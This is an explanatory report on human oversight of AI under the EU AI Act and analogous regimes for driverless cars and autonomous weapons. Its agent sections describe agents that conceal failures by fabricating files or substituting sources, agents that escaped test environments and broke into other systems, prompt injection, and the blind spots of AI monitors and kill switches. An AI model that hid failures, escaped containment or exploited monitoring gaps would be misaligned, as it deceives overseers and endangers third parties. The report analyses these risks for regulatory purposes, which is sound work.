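Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wanted the standards committee, JTC 21, to publish its minutes and working documents, consultants to disclose their clients, and the Commission to make the experts' affiliations public. The Commission replied that it didn't have the affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed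 each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who the others work for.

The Commission pointed to a survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people answered and that the sample may not be representative. A head count also doesn't show who does most of the writing. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting. Consumer and labour groups receive EU funding, but the Commission acknowledges that they struggle with the cost and length of the process. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

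The complainants also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the expertise. This is a good reason not to ban people with commercial interests, but it doesn't justify keeping their identities from the public.

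Access to the texts is a related problem. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission reads the ruling as covering only standards already referenced in the Official Journal. On that reading, people can demand to see a standard only after the comment period has closed. While prEN 18229-3 was open for comment, a charity that wanted to object to its clause on overload might have had to pay to read it. National bodies differ, however, and BSI invited people to read the draft on its website, on a page that shows four comments.

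The standards bodies have some outside supervision. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on JTC 21, though they don't draft or vote. The Commission can refuse to reference a weak standard or write its own specifications, and member states and Parliament can object to a standard even after it has appeared in the Official Journal. Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, among other things. But these checks concern whether a standard matches the Act, and the Act defines how well oversight must work only with the word "effectively". An official could easily reject a draft that omitted the stop button, but would have less basis for rejecting one that set a detection rate of 80%.

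The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review before the Commission approves them. But the Ombudsman also asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and announced this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

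In a letter in April, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court hasn't decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Legislators could settle this themselves, because the Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). They could also have the committee design the test and the Commission set the pass mark in public. The committee knows more than the Commission about how to plant a realistic error, but that doesn't give it a better claim to decide how many applicants may be wrongly turned away.

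## What can oversight mean for an AI agent that acts on its own?

Suppose the supermarket chain gives an AI agent access to its email, its purchasing account and the code of its online shop. The agent books rooms for job interviews, orders supplies and fixes bugs in the online shop, taking 500 actions an hour. If an employee spends 20 seconds approving each action, she needs about 2.8 hours to approve one hour of the agent's work. The chain would need three people to keep up with one agent, which would remove much of the reason for using it.

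### What changes when software acts

A recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, so a recruiter can still ignore a bad ranking. But if an agent emails the wrong applicants, the damage is done before she finds out. An agent that takes 500 actions an hour acts every 7.2 seconds. Even if only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agent has a 39% chance of taking at least one harmful action in any given hour.

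An agent's actions also build on each other. An agent that misreads the date of an interview may book a room, order lunch and email six applicants for the wrong day. Whoever corrects the date must then also change the booking and the lunch order, and write to the applicants again.

An agent's actions can cause harm together even when no single action is wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines low-priority requests. Each refusal may look reasonable, while together they leave a student without enough supervision. Someone who approved the refusals one at a time would probably miss this, and a periodic summary might reveal it only after the student had lost months.

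Oversight gets harder still when several agents divide the work. One agent might agree a later delivery date with a supplier while another schedules staff for the original date. Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of failure, in which one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever operates the layer coordinating the agents should oversee the whole chain. That is sensible when one company runs all the agents, but it may not work when the supplier uses its own agent.

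### Which agents does Article 14 cover?

The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort agents by what they do and whom they affect. Agents that screen job applications or assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. A customer-service agent becomes high-risk if it takes part in certain credit or insurance decisions. Agents that write code, draft marketing material or do research are not high-risk in themselves.

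Article 14 therefore applies to the supermarket's agent if it ranks applicants, but not if it is meant only for booking rooms, buying supplies and repairing the shop.

Much of what agents currently do is outside Article 14. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls made by agents built on the company's Claude models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message, and nearly half of those analysed were for software engineering. Other rules still apply to these agents, including data-protection law and the AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

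### Article 14's verbs, applied to an agent

Article 14's list of what overseers must be able to do is a useful test even for agents that make bookings, buy things or write code, though the article often doesn't cover them.

A hiring tool does one thing, so its provider can list the tool's weaknesses, but an agent's abilities depend on the accounts and programs it can use. An employee overseeing an agent's purchases would need to understand which suppliers' websites it handles badly, how much it can spend, and whether text on a web page could hijack it, an attack called prompt injection. If the company connects the agent to a new payment system in March, the provider's January description is out of date. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, because companies build agents to work without step-by-step instructions.

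**Interpret.** An agent's output includes everything it did as well as its closing message. A message such as "Booked the cheapest suitable train" may leave out that the ticket is non-refundable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by substituting sources or fabricating files, and recommend checking an agent's summary against the raw record of its actions. Similarly, experienced developers often assume that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests, but the tests may not cover the faulty part.

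**Override.** An employee can override an action only if she learns of it before it takes effect. With 7.2 seconds between actions, she can't do this unless the agent waits. A purchase order could sit in a queue for ten minutes with little harm. Delaying a repair to the online shop's checkout would do more harm, since customers can't pay in the meantime.

Whether a person can reverse an agent's action depends mainly on what the action did to the outside world, so an "undo" button supplied by the provider cannot fully reverse every action. Programmers can restore an earlier version of their code in seconds, but that doesn't return the money if the faulty version charged 300 customers twice. A hotel may refund a booking until the evening before, and a supplier has to agree to take back goods. If the agent sends one supplier's confidential prices to another, nobody can make the recipient forget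 them.

The stop function must halt the system in a safe state, but an agent in the middle of a task may not be in one. Suppose an agent is moving interviews for 40 applicants and has cancelled the old rooms but not yet booked the new ones. Halting it then would leave the applicants with nowhere to go. Engineers usually prevent this by arranging tasks so that they can pause only at points where everything is consistent. Here the agent would book the new rooms before cancelling the old ones.

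Some actions have no safe stopping point. Publishing a password does harm at once, so stopping the agent a second later achieves nothing. The only useful control is to require approval beforehand or never give the agent the password. In other cases, stopping the agent causes the harm. If an agent controls the refrigeration in the chain's warehouses, switching it off without a replacement spoils the food. The provider would have to supply a simple fallback, such as a thermostat that holds the last safe temperature.

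### A stop function with a number attached

An inspector can easily measure one part of the stop requirement, the time limit. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system for halting the models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, explains the delay. When someone orders a halt, the system refuses the job's next request to the model, but a stored copy of the earlier permission can remain valid briefly. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

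At the supermarket agent's pace, 35 seconds allows about five more actions. That may be acceptable for room bookings but far too many for bank transfers. The 35 seconds also start only once somebody has decided to stop the job. If an employee needs ten minutes to notice a fault, the agent takes 83 actions before she decides and five more afterwards, so noticing the fault sooner would help much more than stopping the agent faster. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that the agent has already started.

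If OpenAI's control system breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the models' requests are refused by default. This suits research jobs, because little depends on their finishing on time. The refrigeration agent, or at least the thermostat, would need the opposite default. A legal requirement to "stop within 35 seconds" would therefore be incomplete unless it also specified the state the system must end up in.

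### Four ways to oversee the same agent

The table compares four designs for the supermarket's agent. The staff times are rough estimates based on 500 actions an hour.

| Design | Staff time per hour of the agent's work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 2.8 hours, at 20 seconds each | People stop reading what they approve |
| Approval of risky actions only | 20 minutes, for four actions at five minutes each | A risky action may not look risky |
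| Monitoring with power to interrupt | Up to an hour, or less if one person watches several agents | Harm can occur before the person reacts |
| Limits set in advance | Little during the hour, but more before and after it | The limits won't cover every situation |

Programmers have already tried overseeing an AI agent by approving each of its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm plant one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests sent to each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands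 that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they risked less than a programmer working on her own files would. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. If the agent took 500 actions an hour, the supermarket's employee would reach her fiftieth request after six minutes of the agent's work.

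Asking only about risky actions saves nearly all of this time. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. For the supermarket's agent, that would be four actions an hour, and an employee could spend five minutes on each. The estimate is uncertain because a Claude model classified the actions and couldn't see everything that customers' systems did. An agent that mostly emails people and buys things would also have a higher share of irreversible actions than one that edits code. If the share were 10%, spending five minutes on each would take more than four hours for each hour the agent worked.

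Reversibility is still a good basis for choosing what to review. *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026), from the EU's scientific and ethics advisers, similarly recommends stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for deployments that are highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The chain could also submit whole plans for approval. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. The 39% figure suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they noticed dangers, since many may simply have preferred another approach.

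Experienced users move towards monitoring. In the February study, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

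That is plausible, but users mostly interrupt for practical reasons. In 32% of cases they wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A programmer who interrupts because the agent is slow isn't necessarily watching for harm. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once, checks in when he needs to, and goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams. If he ran four agents as fast as the supermarket's, he would be responsible for 2,000 actions an hour.

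The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses require no attention from the overseer until they happen, but an agent won't ask when it is wrong and confident that it is right.

### Limits set in advance

Baum, Kiener and colleagues use the term "anticipatory oversight" for setting limits before an agent starts. The person in charge writes an agenda of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back. When the agent finishes, she reads the record of what it did and revises the agenda for the next task. This resembles what the 2019 ethics guidelines called "human in command", but adds regular inspection.

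For the supermarket's purchases, the agenda might look like this:

- Rule: buy only from approved suppliers.
- Constraint: spend at most €500 on an order.
- Value: prefer local suppliers if their prices are similar.
- Escalation: ask a person if a price has risen by more than 20%.

The chain can enforce the €500 limit with a payment card capped at that amount, which the agent can't exceed whatever errors it makes. It can't enforce the preference for local suppliers this way, because the agent has to judge what counts as similar. Firm limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, as safe but demanding, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

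The design can fail if the employee leaves out a rule, the software cannot represent it, the agent breaks it, or nobody reads the record afterwards. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also create an "illusion of control" by producing impressive agendas and inspection reports that change nothing. An inspector could test for this by asking which rules the chain had changed in the past six months, and why.

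Baum and colleagues argue that advance limits supplement live intervention without replacing it, because the escalation conditions bring a person in while the agent is working. They are answering a lawyer who might object that Article 14 requires oversight while a system is in use, and that writing rules beforehand sounds more like design. Their answer seems right if the agenda's escalation conditions are realistic. An agenda that never led the agent to ask a person anything would be hard to defend as human oversight, though the draft European standard's clause on technically infeasible intervention might help a provider do so.

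A business that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing a detailed agenda for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, a business that took the care to write one would take on more legal duties than one that used the agent with its default settings.

### Can another AI do the overseeing?

Anthropic has largely replaced step-by-step approval in Claude Code with a second AI system that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This "auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. In a test, it blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands (89%), and it did equally well late in a session.

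In this experiment, the AI check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Adding a human approval step after the AI check would therefore have made almost no difference. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110.

Anthropic sells the product and gains when people let it run for longer. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would block. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 720 such attacks against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the firm had optimised these attacks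 against an older model, whereas real attackers can keep adapting theirs to the check.

Monitoring by AI also costs money, but far less than 2.8 hours of staff time for every hour of work. TechSpot reports estimates that OpenAI's monitoring would need roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

Article 14 requires that "natural persons" can oversee a high-risk system, and an AI model is not a natural person. An AI check that blocks actions without any person learning of it is therefore a safety feature but doesn't count as human oversight under Article 14, however well it works.

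People can, however, use such a check as a tool. The article allows providers to build oversight measures into the system and doesn't require a person to see every action. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that an overseer is by definition someone who can intervene but whose involvement isn't necessary for each decision. On that reading, an employee could oversee an agent through an AI monitor if she receives its alerts, can overrule it, and knows from regular tests what it misses. Auto mode has one element of this, since Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

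The legal position would be weaker if the employee received only the monitor's conclusions. She would then depend on one AI system for information about another, and the two might miss the same problems, particularly if one company trained both. She needs some evidence that doesn't pass through the monitor, such as a weekly random sample of the agent's raw actions.

### Does graduated oversight satisfy the law?

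Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make oversight worse. The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also the one who wants the work finished, so she has a reason to approve them. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the training rewards whatever led a tired user to approve quickly, such as a confident summary that leaves out inconvenient details. The next version may then be even harder to oversee.

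Others think companies can solve the problem by matching oversight to risk. The Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve each action in a long chain, and recommends that they make decisions at defined points according to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Companies can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to the AI Act. It describes a person approving or rejecting selected actions as the kind of oversight the Act envisions, and argues that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

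Universal approval may not satisfy even the letter of Article 14, which includes the word "effectively". A provider whose users catch 13.6% of obvious dangers would struggle to show that its oversight is effective, however many approvals it recorded. The article also requires measures to be commensurate with a system's risk and autonomy, which supports graduated oversight. Spain's regulator reads the article more strictly and usually recommends approval in advance for high-risk uses.

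The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend asking for approval only before consequential steps, grouping related actions for review and limiting what an agent may do without permission. They differ more on what should happen over time. The Singapore approach gives an agent more freedom if it performs well, but a 97% approval rate can mean either that the agent is reliable or that its users have stopped reading. A company that relaxed its controls on the basis of approvals would therefore give the most freedom to the agents whose overseers were most tired. It could distinguish reliable agents from inattentive users by planting errors and checking whether users catch them.

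Graduated oversight can probably satisfy Article 14 for an agent with a narrow job, few irreversible actions and firm limits on its access. An agent that ranks job applicants and drafts letters for a recruiter to release might qualify. A general agent with open access to a company's systems seems much less likely to. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Baum and colleagues doubt that present agents meet the conditions for anticipatory oversight. They recommend that, if high-risk agents need such oversight, their deployment be postponed until the conditions can be met.

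### Does the Act reach agents under test?

In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The European Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", according to a Euronews report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

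*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies. It could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

These inquiries concern the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The inquiries don't depend on Article 14, which is separate from these rules and doesn't apply yet.

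Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply to a model under test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an agent that escapes by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

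The Commission could reasonably counter that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that the exemption comes first and that Article 55 covers only models already on the market. The result may therefore depend on whether the models were new or were versions of products that Europeans could already buy.

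## How do driverless-vehicle laws replace the human driver?

Lawmakers have worked out oversight in much more detail for cars than for AI agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the rules on vehicle approval. Those rules and the national laws of Britain and Germany divide the driver's job among the car, the company behind it and, in some designs, a person in the driving seat or a control room.

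### Ten seconds to take over

Some cars can drive themselves on a motorway but may prompt the person in the driving seat to take over, for instance when the lane markings disappear. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers these automated lane keeping systems. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The current version allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

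A car that needs a person to take over issues a transition demand, a visual warning combined with a sound or vibration. It must escalate the warning within four seconds and switch off any film or game on the built-in screen. Meanwhile, it keeps driving. If the person doesn't respond, the car begins stopping by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. In ten seconds it covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. After a severe failure, it may begin stopping immediately.

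The stop is called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and another 163 metres. The car should stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, but that may be its own lane. It stays there until somebody drives it away manually.

The delay is longer if the person faints. The car must check for signs such as blinking or head movements, and must treat the person as unavailable if it can't confirm at least two of them within 30 seconds. It may then give a warning for up to 15 seconds before issuing the transition demand. With the final ten seconds, 55 seconds could pass before the car begins to stop, and at 130 km/h it would travel almost two kilometres in that time. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive, and it must be able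 to do so without the person's help for at least those final ten seconds.

Most people can take the wheel in that time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and less time if the situation was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers take over in a simulator without time pressure. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 when they had been reading, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds.

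In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed over control. At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. Under the UN regulation, a car can check that the driver is holding the wheel and looking at the road, but not whether the driver has understood, for example, that the lane ahead is closed.

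### The British user-in-charge

In Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle who is responsible before, during and after such a handover. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* explains that, to pass the Act's self-driving test, a car must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". The car must therefore be safe without anyone watching it, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system. The British test is a sensible response to the evidence on bored overseers, and to cases such as the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel.

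The Act assigns responsibility to three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company or individual responsible for how the car drives. It must be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing, and must ensure that the car continues to pass the test throughout its life.
- The user-in-charge sits in the driving seat of a car that may ask for help. She must be awake, sober, licensed and able to take over, but she doesn't have to watch the road.
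- The licensed operator oversees a car that has no user-in-charge. It must detect and resolve problems such as breakdowns, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, and using such a car without a licensed operator is an offence.

Suppose a car runs a red light while its user-in-charge is reading email on the built-in screen. She is immune from prosecution for the way the car drove, but if she was drunk, she can still be prosecuted for that. Her immunity can also continue after a handover. If the car gives back control a second before it crosses a stop line, she is liable only if her driving after that falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

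She loses the immunity if she ignores a proper transition demand until the time runs out, although the car must still deal safely with her failure to respond. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if she chose to leave the car there. It also doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised area.

The Act doesn't specify how many seconds a person has to resume control. The department has asked for evidence on how safely people do this and, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, has raised the idea of a minimum interval. The time allowed determines when a person who was lawfully reading becomes responsible for a moving car.

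### A careful and competent driver

The Act requires the government to set a safety benchmark in a statement of safety principles, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A draft in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act allows. This is still higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. When an earlier government proposed the same benchmark, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

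The department argues against a higher standard on the grounds that nobody has defined one and that it would diverge from international rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The department quotes the same careful-and-competent standard from the regulation's draft and expects the rules to take effect in early 2027.

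The government considered a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but decided that small pilots couldn't produce enough data. A rough calculation supports this. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet would need to drive some 600 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred taxis driving 100 miles a day would take more than 160 years to cover that distance. Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing their rates would take fewer miles. The department cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. It cautions that the results come from one company and may not apply to others.

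The draft lists ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. "Careful and competent" is an open standard, but examiners already judge learner drivers in a similar way, and British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated cars. Under the fairness principle, cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, such as cyclists. The department left explainability out of the draft, to be dealt with elsewhere.

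### How far Britain has got

Most of this system isn't operating yet. According to Bourne's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 driverless but not directionless* (2026), both Houses of Parliament must approve the safety principles before they take effect, and the consultation on the draft closed only on 9 September 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that in August the government still hadn't responded to the evidence it had gathered on the wider framework. The government aims to implement the Act in 2027.

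Since 15 May 2026, one part of the law has let companies apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, with or without a safety driver. Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services* (2026). For services like taxis, the local licensing authority must also consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses criteria for that consent beyond driving, including congestion, accessibility and passengers' safety from one another.

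Uber and the British company Wayve started carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September without using this route. Their cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit at the wheel, ready to intervene, and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. No operator in London had by then completed even the first stage of the permit process (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). These drivers therefore do the constant monitoring that the Act is designed to make unnecessary, without a user-in-charge's immunity.

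### Germany's technical supervision

Germany's earlier Act on Autonomous Driving, passed in 2021, allows vehicles without a driver in operating areas approved by the responsible state authority. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervision", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. This person can work from a control room and doesn't have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must alert them when intervention is needed.

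Suppose a delivery lorry blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the only way past is across a solid white line. The shuttle may not break traffic law on its own. It must enter a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping in the safest available place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes a manoeuvre to get round the lorry and sends the supervisor the data she needs to assess it. Even if she approves, the shuttle must check the manoeuvre and must not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

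The supervisor is a human in the loop for the rare manoeuvre that needs her approval, and is otherwise on call. The shuttle is stationary while she decides, so she has time to think. If she deactivates the system, the shuttle must bring itself to a safe stop, so she never has to steer it remotely through traffic.

The vehicle's owner must make sure somebody carries out these duties. When adopted in 2022, the ordinance implementing the Act required supervisors to have an engineering or technical qualification and a driving licence. These requirements make supervisors expensive to employ, but the law doesn't limit each supervisor to one vehicle.

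### Remote helpers for American robotaxis

American robotaxi companies employ similar staff, but no federal standards cover them. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on questions to seven companies. Their remote staff generally can't steer or brake. They answer queries from the car's software or suggest what the car should do, and the software remains in control. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

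Waymo has about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One person can't watch 43 cars at once, but the helpers could still step in often. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, almost three for every car. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them.

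An average also doesn't show sudden peaks. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time. Waymo acknowledged that the backlog delayed some responses and added to congestion.

A Waymo car contacts a remote worker when it meets an ambiguous situation, and it can reject the worker's suggestions, the company explained in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Because these workers don't watch for mistakes, they can't catch an error that the car hasn't detected. The car may also fail to catch a worker's error. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

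Markey particularly criticises Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines. Half of Waymo's remote workers are overseas and need only a local driving licence. Messages between these workers and the cars take an average of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay would matter a lot if staff drove the cars remotely, but much less when they are advising a stationary car. The licences seem the more serious concern, since a worker who has never had to learn American school-bus rules may misjudge the kind of situation they are advising on.

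Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and is preparing legislation. Another legislator asked the Transportation Department to look into the workers in the Philippines. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas now requires companies to have a licence and an emergency-response plan, after robotaxis blocked first responders. Nobody inside a robotaxi without a steering wheel could take over, and federal regulators are clearing the way for such cars, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

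### Why this works on roads

Under both British and German law, an authority approves where a vehicle may drive itself, the vehicle must have a fallback that works without human help, and a named person or company must deal with what goes wrong. In the United States, remote staff support driverless vehicles, but no federal rule specifies what those staff must know or how quickly they must respond.

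The method works only when stopping is a reasonable fallback. A car can usually pull over within seconds and wait, but an aircraft in flight can't, and software agents often have no equivalent safe state. Even on roads, a stop that is safe for the passengers can block an ambulance, and a car stranded in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it.

Regulators can also easily limit where and when a car drives itself. They can approve a particular motorway or city district and exclude snow, and the car can usually detect when it is about to leave those limits. The boundaries of an office agent's task are much less clear, because an ordinary email can lead it from booking a room to negotiating a contract.

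Legislators could also draw on more than a century of traffic law, driving tests and accident records when they defined a good driver, whereas recruitment has no comparable test. The police usually learn of a car's serious mistake within minutes, but an employer may never learn that its software rejected the best applicant.

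## What does "meaningful human control" mean for weapons?

Regulators decide which roads a driverless car may use, but no international authority approves weapons that choose their own targets, and each government reviews its own weapons. Since about 2013, diplomats and campaigners have argued over how much control people must keep over these weapons, often using the phrase "meaningful human control".

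International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to these weapons. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These duties fall on people, so a commander still has to meet them when a machine picks the target.

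### A phrase most governments could accept

The British campaign group Article 36, named after a treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Governments soon took up the subject under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

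Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two situations that almost everyone rejects. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding why. Few governments want to defend either, so the phrase "meaningful human control" was easy to support. But it leaves open how much control is enough in the cases between them, such as when a commander releases a drone over a field and lets it find its own targets.

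Governments can therefore agree on the need for human control but disagree on how to regulate it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial transcript, records statements from Austria and Russia in September 2026. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and Russia's called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law. Austria wants a treaty, but Russia opposes one and wants each state to choose its own forms of control.

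### Eight seconds to decide

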